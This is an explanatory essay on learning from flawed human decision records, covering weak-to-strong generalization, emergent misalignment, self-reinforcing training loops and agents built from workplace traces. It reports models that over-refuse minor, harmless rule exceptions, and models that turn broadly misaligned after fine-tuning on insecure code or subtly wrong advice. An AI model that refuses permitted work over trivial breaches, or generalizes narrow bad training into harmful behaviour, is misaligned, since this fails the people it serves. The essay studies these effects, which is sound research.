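They first trained a small model on correct answers to a task and had it answer new questions, some of them wrongly. They then fine-tuned a larger model on those answers, meaning that they trained it further on this one task. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct answers, which showed the best it could be expected to do. They called this the ceiling, and measured success by

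share of the gap recovered = (student - supervisor) / (ceiling - supervisor).

In one test with photographs, the supervisor was an old image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time, so a student that imitated it perfectly would also have scored 56.6%. The student reached 64.2%, and the ceiling was 74.9%, so it recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 percentage points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or about 42%.

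On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. Burns and colleagues suggest that the larger model already had most of the knowledge it needed, and that it mainly learned from the flawed answers which task to do. The students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, which was the task most like learning priorities from a record.

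The researchers also tried rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the typical recovery on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method works only if the student's confident predictions tend to be right. It didn't help on every set of questions and sometimes made results worse.

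### Which mistakes the student copies

Students copied some of their supervisors' errors even when they did better overall. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping training at the peak would have raised recovery by about 15 percentage points on the language questions, but finding the peak required the correct answers.

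The kind of error mattered as much as the number of errors. Burns and colleagues made several sets of flawed answers with the same error rate. In some they changed answers at random, and in others they changed the answers to the longest questions or to those easiest for the stronger model. Recovery varied widely between these sets. Students quickly learned errors that followed a simple rule, such as always getting long questions wrong, but they often still learned the task when the errors were random.

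In the most extreme test, the researchers added the supervisor's answer to the question, so the student only had to repeat it. Average recovery fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With the reward for confidence, it fell from about 80% to about 5%.

The inspector's error about the hardener is also easy to imitate, because "trust the gauge" fully describes it. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may represent human behaviour well, which would make human errors easier to copy than a small model's errors. Their student models had also learned from a great deal of human writing before the experiment. If nobody has written about the hardener, a factory's system has nothing to check the log against.

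### Where the method stands

Later researchers have tried to work out when the student will improve on its teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) summarizes an influential earlier result as

student's error ≤ teacher's error - (misfit - ε).

The misfit is how far the student's predictions differ from the teacher's answers, and ε is an error term. If ε is small, the student improves on the teacher by about the size of the misfit. However, such results often assume that the student can represent the right answer exactly, and the paper's criticism is that they don't explain why a larger student is usually needed. Without the assumptions behind the inequality, disagreement isn't evidence of improvement, so a factory can't conclude that its system is right because it disagrees with the inspector.

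*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) attributes the method's main limits to the quality of the weak teacher model and to what the training rewards. It also advises against training for too long, since the student then fits the teacher's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three possible explanations from earlier work for why the student improves at all: it can represent more than the teacher, its training restrains it more, or its training stops before it has absorbed the errors. The paper then studies a case where the first and last explanations don't apply, because both models have the same capacity and the student trains to the end.

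According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a teacher's accuracy is also a poor guide to how much a student will learn from that teacher. The paper proves, for a simplified kind of student, that only some of a teacher's errors pass to the student. Weighting several teachers by their own errors can therefore give far worse results than the best weighting for that student. Suppose two inspectors each get 5% of batches wrong, one making all her mistakes on hardener and the other making hers at random. A system can average out the random mistakes but will learn the hardener mistakes as if they were a rule.

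*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) comes closest to studying a biased record. It used image classifiers whose teacher models had learned from unbalanced data. In one dataset, the type of bird usually matched the background, and only 5% of the training photographs broke the pattern. A teacher model trained on few exceptions may classify the bird by the background.

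The students still outperformed their biased teachers in all four datasets when the new photographs had the same imbalance. Their advantage unexpectedly shrank as the new photographs became more balanced, probably because the teacher then had to label more of the cases it handled worst. If the same inspector judges every batch, collecting a more representative set of batches might therefore make a system worse.

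As a remedy, Liu and colleagues retrained the student on the examples it was most confident about, with a smaller penalty for contradicting the teacher's answers. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons. On the bird photographs, the lowest accuracy for any group was on average 21% higher than with ordinary training.

These teachers learned from essentially correct answers but made mistakes because they had seen too few exceptions, like an inspector who has rarely handled the hardener. An inspector with a faulty manual is a harder case, because experience wouldn't correct her mistakes.

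### Bad advice with wider effects

A system trained on flawed examples may also learn more than the specific mistakes in them. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

Wrong advice is closer to a mistaken decision than insecure code is. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of several fields, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. An obviously wrong answer might tell someone never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong answers contained more technical detail and were harder to spot. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the wrong answers.

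Training on wrong advice made the model broadly misaligned whichever field the advice came from, and more so than training on insecure code did. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. This is a concern for decision records, because an expert's long-standing mistake will usually look competent.

Further training alone doesn't produce the effect. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) notes that harmless versions of the same datasets don't lead to comparable misalignment. It also notes that researchers have reproduced the effect in several families of models. One possible explanation is that a model learns to write as a malicious character would, because such a character would give the advice in the training data. Similarly, a model fine-tuned on facts from a particular century reasons about other subjects as if it were living in that century.

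If this explanation is right, a language model trained on the inspector's log might learn to play down dangers in general, instead of just learning to release batches with hardener. A developer who tested the model only on batches of goods would miss the difference. She would also have to ask it about other subjects, such as medicines or electrical wiring.

The effect depends on what else is in the training data. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-IT, on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up extreme sports. Half of each training set was ordinary conversation. Of the six fine-tuned models, only the Qwen3-8B model trained on financial advice became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18%, give or take 8 percentage points. The rates for the other five were negligible.

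The researchers conclude that the ordinary conversations suppressed the effect, since the same kinds of bad advice had caused broad misalignment in earlier work. Because of the exception, a developer can't rely on mixing alone. Real decision records are already mixed, since most entries are sound. But the people who made the bad decisions meant well, whereas the researchers in these experiments wrote or chose the bad advice for its faults. It is therefore uncertain whether training on a well-meant record with one recurring mistake would affect a system's behavior more widely.

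*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* looks for the training examples that cause the misalignment, which could help developers remove or reduce them. It also describes earlier attempts to keep a model's narrow bad behaviour while preventing the broad kind, none of which succeeded perfectly. That limit matters less to the factory, which doesn't want to keep the error about the hardener, but nobody there knows which entries to remove.

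### When a system's decisions enter the record

An error can grow if a system's own decisions go into the log that trains its successor. It may already have grown in the first system. The inspector released 88% of the time, so a system that always takes the most common action releases 100% of the time. This removes her slips, which were her only correct decisions about the hardener.

Suppose the log contains 1,000 of her decisions about the hardener, 880 of them releases, and the system adds 1,000 releases a year. Releases make up 94% of the entries after one year and 96% after two, so the case for releasing looks stronger even though nobody has made a new judgment.

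A simple model shows when such an error keeps growing. Suppose people set the cutoff one percentage point too high. They still decide a share h of each year's cases, and the current system decides the rest. The next system learns from that year's log and multiplies the average error in it by a factor a. Then

next system's error = a × [(1 - h) × current system's error + h × 1 point].

If a is 1, every system copies the error, which stays at 1 point. If a is 1.1 and people decide a fifth of the cases, the error rises to about 1.8 points and levels off. If they decide only 5%, it keeps growing. People would have to decide more than about 9% of the cases to stop that growth.

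Human decisions have the opposite effect if each system corrects part of the error. When a is 0.9, the error levels off at about 0.64 points if people decide a fifth of the cases, but would shrink towards zero if they decided none. These values of a are invented. To measure the real value, a developer would have to compare successive systems against a standard that none of them had influenced.

Burns and colleagues tested one such chain on chess puzzles. A small model trained a slightly larger one, which trained a larger one still, which trained the largest. The largest model recovered more of the gap this way than when it learned directly from the smallest. The same approach helped only a little on language questions in early tests, and not at all in predicting which replies people prefer. A company that retrains the same model on its own output also doesn't get the advantage of a larger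 model at each step, so the chess result doesn't rule out amplification.

The accounts of St George's are evidence that the program copied existing bias, but they don't show that the bias grew. However, the school gave up one protection against growth when it let the computer do all the initial selection, because there were no new gradings by people to compare with the program's. IEEE Spectrum adds that many staff regarded the program as unquestionable.

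The factory can reduce the risk by marking which decisions a system made, so a developer can leave them out of the next training set. It can also have people decide a random share of cases without seeing the system's recommendation. This prevents the recommendation from influencing their decisions but won't remove an error they already share.

### Evidence from outside the record

Testing a system on decisions hidden from it can't reveal an error found throughout the record, because the hidden decisions contain the same error. St George's tested its program in much the same way, by comparing it with the panel, and the program did well.

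The school's student numbers looked reassuring too. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) explains that many of these students had found places through clearing, the process by which British universities fill vacancies after exam results come out. About 37% of non-Caucasian entrants came through clearing, compared with 11% of Caucasian entrants. The program was marking down non-Caucasian applicants when shortlisting, but many of them later got the grades the school required.

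Those grades were evidence from outside the program's decisions, and they suggested that the program was underrating a group of applicants. The commission got the standard that race and sex should not influence selection from the law. It could not have derived that standard from the grades or from any number of past admissions.

The commission also recommended that the national application form include a question about racial origin. As Lowry and Macpherson explain, the share of students from minorities means little unless the school knows what share of applicants they make up. Without that information, even people looking for discrimination in the record can miss it.

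The factory needs a physical test for the hardener, and it could keep samples from 100 batches for two years and count how many crack. At the true rate of 6%, about six should crack. If the risk were really 2%, as the gauge indicates, six or more would crack less than 2% of the time. A system that knew something about the chemistry might recommend holding these batches much sooner. That recommendation would be a mistake when judged against the log, but the factory could treat it as a reason to start the test.

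## New cases and the use of stated reasons

A physical test can show whether the hardener cracks, but it can't show what the inspector's past decisions imply for a new kind of batch. Suppose every batch in her log came in steel drums, and she held those with a risk above 3.3% and released the rest. Then the first batch in plastic drums arrives, with a reading of 2%.

Every decision in her log fits the rule "hold above 3.3%", but also fits "hold above 3.3% in steel drums and above 1% in plastic ones". She would release the new batch under the first rule and hold it under the second. A longer log of steel drums would fit both rules equally well.

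### Continuing a pattern

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point with an invented word in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A thing is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every green emerald examined before that date is therefore also grue, so the same emeralds seem to support both the prediction that an emerald first examined later will be green and the prediction that it will be blue.

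Goodman argued that whether a definition needs to mention a date depends on which words we start with, so the date in the definition of "grue" is no reason to dismiss it. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need to mention the date to define "green". His solution was to prefer words that people have already used in many predictions, so the choice depends on people's past usage rather than on anything about emeralds.

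Saul Kripke gave a similar example in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. All her past sums fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the same answer as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. When she works out 68 + 57, a sceptic asks why 125, rather than 5, fits what she has always meant by "plus". The sceptic goes further than Goodman by arguing that nothing in her past behaviour or her mind settles the question.

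A more ordinary version of that claim can apply in the factory, whether or not we accept the claim itself. The inspector may never have thought about plastic drums. If so, she doesn't yet have a rule for them that could be learned from the log.

Neither argument shows that people can't learn from examples. Children see a limited number of sums, and nearly all of them go on to add larger numbers in the same way because they share a tendency to continue the pattern that way. An AI system also has such tendencies, which may or may not match ours.

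In arithmetic, systems trained on short examples sometimes learn procedures that also work on longer ones. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) describes systems that learn procedures for binary arithmetic from inputs of up to three or five digits. The researchers also constructed rival procedures that work on every input of that length but stop too early on longer ones. The rivals are only slightly more complicated, with 14 and 38 internal states compared with 11 and 32 for the correct procedures. Even so, in each of the larger sets of experiments, five of the six training set-ups produced a system that worked up to the limit of the tests. The examples fit both kinds of procedure, so the preference for the correct one must have come from how the researchers built and trained the systems.

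In other tasks the tendencies don't match. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Getting the coin and going to that spot had earned the same reward throughout training, and the agent had learned to go to the spot rather than get the coin.

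### What a reason can add

Suppose the inspector had written "a steel drum will contain a leak" beside some of her releases. Every drum in the log was steel, so more decisions about steel drums could not have shown that the drum mattered. Her remark does show this, and it suggests that plastic drums may need more caution.

The remark doesn't specify a cutoff for plastic. It also needs interpreting, and Kripke's sceptic could ask what she meant by "contain" when she had only seen steel. In practice, people who share a language rarely have this trouble. A language model has learned from vast amounts of human writing, so it may get more from her remark than a program given only readings and decisions.

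### Flour for one cent too much

DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, tested whether explanations help a model judge as people do. They wrote ten scenarios, each with a rule and a reason to break it. In one, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and has said not to pay more than 10 dollars, but the cheapest flour in the shop costs more. Each scenario had six versions that differed in how far they departed from the rule; the price of the flour, for example, ranged from 10.01 to 25 dollars.

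The researchers asked 303 people in the United States whether they would make an exception, and then asked them why. Each person saw one randomly chosen version of every scenario. Of those who saw each version, 92% would buy the flour at $10.01, 83% would drive through a red light to help someone who had fainted, and 79% would approve welfare benefits for a family whose income was $1 above the limit. Their answers depended on the size of the breach. About 91% refused a delivery 15 miles outside the permitted area, but 60% approved one 0.01 miles outside it.

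Five language models almost always refused, however small the breach was. One objected that flour at $10.01 exceeded the friend's budget, "even if only by a small amount". GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini refused significantly more often than people did in all 60 versions, and GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.2 did so in all but a few. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their refusal rates are weak evidence about current systems.

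DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues tried three remedies. First, they told GPT-4o to decide based on consequences, duties or good character. It still refused more often than people did in 175 of the 180 combinations of version and ethical framework. When asked to consider the consequences of buying the flour, it reasoned that the extra cent might upset the friend. The instruction didn't specify how much each outcome mattered, and GPT-4o gave the extra cent more weight than nearly any person would.

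The second remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini reason step by step before answering. This reduced the average gap between its refusal rate and people's from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points.

Finally, the researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on people's answers to one scenario at a time. Some copies learned from 303 yes-or-no answers, and others from 50 answers with explanations.

| Version of GPT-4o | Average gap from people's refusal rates |
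|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 42.7 points |
| 303 yes-or-no answers, same scenario | 29.3 points |
| 50 answers with explanations, same scenario | 15.9 points |
| 50 answers with explanations, other scenarios | 24.5 points |

The copies trained on explanations came much closer to people's answers despite seeing a sixth as many decisions. They gave their verdict before their explanation, as the people in the training data had done, so they weren't using the written explanation to reach the verdict. The benefit must have come from what they learned from the explanations during training.

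The comparison isn't quite even. OpenAI's platform rejected many of the training sets, so the researchers could test explanations on five scenarios and bare answers on only four of those. The explained answers were also longer, with roughly 900 words in 50 of them, compared with 303 for the bare answers. Training another copy of the model on irrelevant explanations of the same length would show how much of the benefit came from the reasons.

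In the last row of the table, each copy trained on explanations answered nine scenarios that weren't in its training, and its answers were closer to people's than the original model's were. The copies might have improved just by refusing less often, so the researchers compared each copy's refusal rates with people's rates for the wrong versions of each scenario, for example by treating flour at 25 dollars as flour at 10.01 dollars. Almost none of these mismatched comparisons gave a gap as small as the correct comparison did, so the copies had learned something about which breaches people excuse. The researchers also report that copies trained on answers alone didn't improve on new scenarios, but they give no figures.

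A model can also have a small gap without having good judgment. At the edge of the delivery area, a model that approved at random 60% of the time would have almost no gap, while one that always sided with the 60% majority would have a gap of 40 points. The study's participants were also members of the public, and professionals might follow the rules more closely.

Explanations can also change what a model learns from the same examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on artificial documents discussing a "model spec", a description of how a model should behave. They then fine-tuned the models on examples of the behaviour they wanted. They found that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which spec the earlier documents had discussed. The factory could use such documents to tell a system why drums matter.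 If the explanation were wrong, the system might learn the wrong lesson even from a good log.

### What a precedent settles

For centuries, courts have used records of past decisions to decide new cases. In common-law countries such as England, a court's decision can bind later courts in similar cases. If a new case differs in an important way, the judge can distinguish it, which means ruling that the old decision still stands but doesn't cover the new facts. A court with enough authority can instead overrule the old decision, so later courts no longer have to follow it.

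In a log that records only decisions, an overruling and a distinction would both look like an unexpected release after a series of holds. But a system should stop learning from the old entries after an overruling, while after a distinction it should keep them and learn an exception.

In *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011), the philosopher John Horty built on work by Grant Lamond to give an exact account of what a precedent settles. On this account, a court that decides a case for a stated reason also decides that this reason outweighs all the reasons on the other side. Later courts can add to this ranking but must not contradict it.

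Suppose an inspector has two reasons to hold a batch, because its seal is scuffed and the customer is a hospital. She also has two reasons to release it, because the order is late and the factory has made the product for years without trouble. She holds the batch and writes "scuffed seal" as her reason. She has therefore ranked a scuffed seal above a late order and a trusted product together, and so above either of them alone.

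The next batch also has a scuffed seal and a late order, but the customer is a paint shop. She has to hold it, because releasing it would put the late order above the scuffed seal, contrary to her first decision. If she had written "scuffed seal and hospital" the first time, she would have shown only that the two reasons together outweighed the late order, and she could now either hold or release the batch.

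There are nine ways to combine at least one of these reasons for holding with at least one reason for releasing. Without a stated reason, her first decision settles only the three combinations that include both the seal and the hospital. With "scuffed seal" as the reason, it settles all six that include the seal. If she had written "hospital", it would have settled the six that include the hospital, three of which do not include the seal.

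A third batch has a scuffed seal and a late order, but it passed a leak test. Nothing in the log ranks the seal against a leak test, so she can distinguish this batch and release it, as long as she gives the test as a reason. She can't release it just because the order is late, since she has already ranked lateness below the seal.

Horty's account needs no weights, and it leaves open any comparison that nobody has made. A weighted sum gives an answer for every batch, even when the log provides no basis for one. A system based on precedents could report that a case is unsettled and pass it to a person. But the basic version of Horty's account treats each reason as either present or absent, so it can't distinguish a 4% risk from a 40% one. Real logs may also contain contradictory rankings, and someone with authority then has to decide which to overrule.

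### Judges and models

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), Nicholas Caputo argues that law and AI development face the same problem, and he compares precedents to training data. Judges and models both find patterns in past material and extend them to new situations, but several patterns may fit equally well. A judge then chooses among them by considering justice, policy or principle, and records her reasons to guide later judges. Developers likewise try to give a model principles that can override the most probable continuation of its data.

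Caputo relates two theories of law to two ways of training models. Ronald Dworkin thought judges should interpret past decisions in light of the principles that best justify them. Caputo compares this to Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to revise its answers using a written list of principles. Cass Sunstein emphasizes reasoning by analogy from one case to another, which resembles methods that give a model decided cases to consult.

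Sunstein also observed that judges often agree on a result without agreeing on the theory behind it. This helps a court reach a decision, but it makes the record harder to apply to new cases. Five inspectors might agree to hold a batch, each for a different reason, and then disagree about the next one.

The comparison between judges and models has limits. Caputo notes that precedent sometimes obliges judges to follow decisions they disagree with. A model has no such obligation, and how much a past case affects its answers depends on its training and instructions. A judge who departs from precedent usually has to explain why, and a higher court can reverse her, while a model's departure from past cases may go unnoticed.

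### When the written reason isn't the real one

A stated reason helps predict someone's next decision only if it reflects how she decides. Joseph Hutcheson, an American federal judge, wrote in 1929 that he waited for a hunch about the right result and worked out the justification afterwards. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the switch, and some praised features that only the rejected face had.

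The inspector could make the same kind of mistake by writing "scuffed seal" when she was worried about the batch going to a hospital. The factory can check for this in her other decisions. If she holds 90% of scuffed batches bound for hospitals but only 10% of similar scuffed batches bound for paint shops, the seal alone doesn't explain much about why she holds a batch.

Even then, her written reason may be useful. In law, a judge's stated reason guides later courts whether or not it was the real reason for the decision. The factory could likewise adopt "scuffed seals outweigh late orders" as its policy, because people can examine a written ranking and object to it. But a written reason can also hide a bad motive. The selectors at St George's could have given respectable reasons for rejecting applicants with foreign names, and a system trained on those reasons might have learned to discriminate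 and to justify it convincingly.

In the flour experiment, people also explained their answers after giving them. Some of these explanations were probably rationalizations, but they still helped the model predict what other people would accept. An excuse that people consider good is evidence of their shared standards, even if it doesn't accurately describe how any one of them decided.

### Asking when the record is ambiguous

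If several rules fit the log, a system can ask about a case on which they disagree. The section on weighted sums described four rules that fit the same four decisions. The system could first ask the inspector whether she would hold or release a batch that could injure someone, if the risk is 1% and the delay would cost 50,000 euros. If she would hold it, only the constraint and the ordered checklist remain, and the system could distinguish between them by asking about an ordinary batch with a 5% risk and the same delay. If she would release it, the system could distinguish the weighted sum from the context-dependent weights by asking about an ordinary batch in the last week of the month. Two answers are enough to identify one of the four rules, though she may be using a fifth that the system hasn't considered.

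Merker and colleagues' robot asked people for new demonstrations of carrying a cup, and their work shows that much depends on how the answers are interpreted. In simulations, the person first gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two considerations, such as the distance to a laptop. The robot generally learned the right objective faster when it asked for demonstrations about the considerations that seemed neglected than when it asked about random ones.

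Real people changed what they tried to show when the robot named the consideration, and most reported concentrating on it. When the robot instead showed them the path it would currently take, they often misidentified what it was unsure about.

What the robot learned improved slightly, but only when the researchers treated the new demonstrations as evidence mainly about the consideration the robot had named. When they weighted every consideration equally in every demonstration, the learned objective got worse. When they used the more favourable weighting for all three kinds of request, the differences between the requests were no longer statistically significant. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from knowing what a person was attending to, and an inspector also provides that information when she writes down a reason.

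The robot explained its own uncertainty but never asked people for their reasons. Merker and colleagues suggest that it could first ask whether a consideration matters at all. The inspector could answer yes or no, while further demonstrations would take more of her time and might still be ambiguous.

### Training in one situation to change another

Sometimes a developer can train a system only on situations that differ from the ones she cares about. Gao and Wolitzky analyse this problem in a 2026 model, where training in some situations shapes behaviour in others. In their model, the best training may over-correct, making the system less accurate in the situations it is trained on.

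An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A system treats a faulty batch of either paint or glue as a loss of 100,000 euros, but the right figure for both is 300,000. The developer can train it only on paint. A share s of any change in the figure for paint carries over to glue. If s is one half and she stops training when the figure for paint is correct, the figure for glue will be only 200,000 euros.

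She could do better by going further. Suppose she wants to minimize the sum of the two squared errors, so that one large error counts for more than two half its size. The best change to the figure for paint is then

200,000 × (1 + s)/(1 + s²).

When s is one half, this is 240,000 euros. The figure for paint becomes 340,000, which is too high, and the figure for glue becomes 220,000, which is closer than before. The system will now hold paint batches with a risk between 2.9% and 3.3%, which it should release. If glue were nine times as common as paint, and she weighted the errors accordingly, she would raise the figure for paint to about 438,000 euros.

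The formula also shows that over-correcting paint helps only if part of the change, but not all of it, carries over to glue. If s is zero, training on paint doesn't affect glue, so she should just get paint right. If s is one, correcting paint also corrects glue. If s is negative, training on paint makes glue worse, so she should stop before paint is fully correct. To use over-correction, she has to know roughly how much of the change carries over.

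For language models, it can be hard to predict how far training will carry over to new cases. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues found that training on one scenario reduced the gap by about 27 points in that scenario and 18 in others, so roughly two-thirds of the improvement carried over. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that rewarding OpenAI models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios also improved their behaviour in domains outside the training. The experiments with bad advice showed that harmful behaviour can spread too. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures* (2026) presents models built to succeed in training but fail to generalize. These constructions are deliberately simple, and they show that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

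Researchers also disagree about why training carries over. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) sets out several hypotheses. One is that a model learns the simplest feature that fits its training data, such as tone or format, and its behaviour changes wherever that feature earns a reward. Another is that training shifts the model's general character. A third is that traits spread together in models if they tend to occur together in people. The developer could arrive at different values of s for the same training under different hypotheses.

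Mathematical guarantees don't remove this uncertainty. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) examines how many requirements a system must learn from before it can meet others in the same family. Each requirement specifies what counts as an error, which cases it covers and how much error is acceptable. The answer depends on assumptions about how the training requirements relate to the others.

The factory could estimate s for glue by having the inspector judge a few dozen glue batches and comparing her decisions with those the system makes before and after training on paint. It can't do this for a product it hasn't started making, so over-correcting on paint to prepare for that product would be risky.

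## AI agents built from workplace decisions and corrections

Some companies already build AI agents from records like the inspector's log. An agent is a program, usually based on a language model, that carries out a task in several steps, such as looking up an order, checking a policy and entering a decision. Developers often leave the language model unchanged and turn past decisions and corrections into written rules for it to follow.

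### From screen recordings to rules

Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Policy*, describe the whole procedure at a large Chinese logistics carrier. When someone appeals against a ruling on who is liable for a damaged parcel, an auditor looks through several computer systems, approves or rejects the appeal, and assigns it a category. The researchers, who work for the delivery company SF Express, built an agent for this task in five steps:

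1. They recorded which windows two auditors opened, what they clicked and what they typed in 555 cases.
2. A model that can read screenshots turned the recordings into case records, listing what the auditor looked at, what they decided and why. This produced 476 usable records.
3. A language model drafted a rulebook from the records.
4. The agent applied the rules to 10 to 20 new cases, and the researchers compared its decisions with the auditors'.
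5. They grouped the errors by cause, such as a missing rule or two conflicting rules, and changed the rulebook to fix each cause. They then went back to step 4, for eight rounds in all.

The reasons in these records are the model's guesses from what happened on screen, since the auditors didn't write explanations for it.

The first draft of the rulebook didn't help. Five language models agreed with the auditors in 69.2% of cases on average when they used it and 70.3% without any rules. Agreement rose to 78.9% with the revised rulebook, but on the same cases the researchers had used to revise it. On 40 new cases, the models were no better at predicting whether auditors would approve an appeal with the revised rulebook than with the first draft (75.1% against 76.4%). They were much better at predicting the category (52.2% against 36.4%). The categories are the company's own, so a language model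 is unlikely to know how auditors use them.

A language model can also do the revising. Zha and colleagues put the cost of eight automated rounds at 5 to 10 dollars, compared with about 70 hours of experts' time.

Other researchers have used parts of this procedure. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), a language model analysed expert maths tutors' conversations and described how the tutors seemed to make decisions. Its descriptions led to better tutoring responses than the tutors' own descriptions did, except when the model had seen very few conversations. *Agent Gym* (2026) describes a system that starts from corrections instead. An expert explains in ordinary language what the agent should have done, and the system proposes a rule. The system then narrows the rule until it no longer changes cases it shouldn't affect, and a person has to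 approve the rule.

### Three unwritten conventions

The most convincing result in *Trace2Policy* is the discovery of three conventions that the auditors followed but nobody had written down.

One problem concerned the codes that show who is liable. The software displays a case's current code, which an auditor may have changed during the review. A rule from the third round treated the code for shared liability as a reason to reject an appeal, even though an auditor might have entered that code while granting the appeal. The problem came to light when accuracy fell from 90% to 70% in the fifth round. Accuracy recovered after the researchers told the agent to rely on the words describing what the reviewer did. Each round had so few cases that the fall amounts to only a handful of errors.

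The second convention was that "C:" at the start of a reviewer's comment meant the reviewer was reassigning liability, which implied approval. The third was that headquarters might act on a case without granting what the person had asked for.

An agent that doesn't know these conventions will misread the record, and adding more cases to the first draft might not have revealed them. But all three only help the agent work out what someone has already done, not decide whether an appeal deserves to succeed.

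### Barely better than approving everything

For daily use, a member of the team turned the rules into an ordinary computer program and kept improving it for 22 days. Zha and colleagues evaluated it on three sets of cases, 3,349 in total. The fairest test used the 1,462 cases they had collected before the 22 days began. The program agreed with the auditors on 77.3% of them, while a program that approved every appeal would have agreed on 76.6%. The 77.3% has a margin of error of 2 percentage points either way, so the difference could be due to chance.

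Accuracy is a poor measure of how well the program identifies appeals to reject, because auditors approve most appeals. The auditors rejected about 23 of every 100 appeals. The program rejected about 13, of which the auditors had also rejected about 7. Compared with approving every appeal, the program therefore corrected about seven errors and introduced about six.

Rejection-class F1 measures how well a system finds the rejections. It combines precision, the share of the system's rejections that are correct, with recall, the share of all correct rejections that it finds:

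F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The program identified rejections with a precision of 53% and a recall of 29%, for an F1 score of 0.38. A perfect system scores 1, and one that approves everything scores 0. So the program had learned something about rejections but missed most of them.

Whether this makes the program useful depends on how bad each kind of error is. In every 100 cases, approving everything produces 23 wrong approvals, while the program produces 16 wrong approvals and 6 wrong rejections. If a wrong approval is five times as bad as a wrong rejection, the program does better, with a weighted error total of 16 × 5 + 6 = 86 against 23 × 5 = 115. If a wrong rejection is five times as bad instead, the program does worse, with 16 + 6 × 5 = 46 against 23. Neither accuracy nor F1 accounts for this difference in severity. According to a comment in the program's code,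 wrong rejections are preferable because someone can review them again, while an approval is irreversible. A person wrote that preference into the code, and the researchers didn't test whether the auditors' decisions implied it.

Much of the program's accuracy comes from a rule that approves any appeal the earlier rules don't settle. When the researchers let the language model Claude Opus 4.6 decide those appeals, accuracy on the 1,462 cases fell to 74.4% because the model rejected too many.

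All these figures are based on the assumption that the auditors' decisions were correct. The auditors saw the agent's recommendation before deciding, so any mistaken recommendation they accepted counted as correct. Zha and colleagues call this their most important caveat and propose a study in which auditors decide without seeing the recommendation.

The researchers also tested the rules on 139 of the original cases that they hadn't used to revise them. Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 82.7% of these without any rules, 74.1% with the first draft and 77.2% with the revised rules. A smaller model, Haiku 4.5, also did best without rules. The researchers suggest that strong models follow an explicit rule even when their own reasoning is better. But with the revised rules, Opus found 90% of the rejections, compared with 56% without them, but it also made more wrong rejections. Its F1 rose from 0.60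 to 0.65.

### Making corrections last

Agents often lose a correction when a conversation ends, so users have to repeat it. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) describes a system designed to prevent this. The system uses a language model to rewrite each correction as a command and record the situation in which it applies. For example, a user might tell the agent which measure of revenue to use for large clients. When that situation comes up again, the system adds the command to the agent's instructions. It also looks for lessons in the agent's own failed attempts to use software tools.

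The researchers tested the system in 71 scenarios involving financial analysis or customer support. In each, they corrected an agent's work on one invented company and then gave it a similar task about another. On average, the agent met 10% of the requirements with no memory of the corrections, 55% when a search only retrieved passages from the earlier conversations, and 95% with the full system. In scenarios where the lesson came from the agent's own failed attempts, it met 10% with plain retrieval and 90% with the full system.

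When users have given conflicting corrections, the system follows the current user's own rule if there is one. If not, it uses the rule with the most corrections, and if there is no majority, it applies neither. Suppose one supervisor wants batches with scuffed seals held and another wants them released. Each would get an agent that follows his own rule. For a third supervisor with no rule of his own, the agent would follow whichever rule had more corrections, though the difference may only reflect who had worked more shifts.

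The 95% figure needs an independent test. Vahdat and Vaezipoor did the work at Georgian AI Lab, which belongs to an investment firm, and their team built the system, the versions it outperformed and the test. The language model GPT-4 graded the answers against a list of requirements, although a program checked the requirements that it could verify exactly.

Even a perfect score would show only that the agent followed its corrections. Suppose the inspector's supervisor objects only to releases that turn out badly. An agent that learns from those objections to hold every similar batch will make bad decisions even though it follows every correction.

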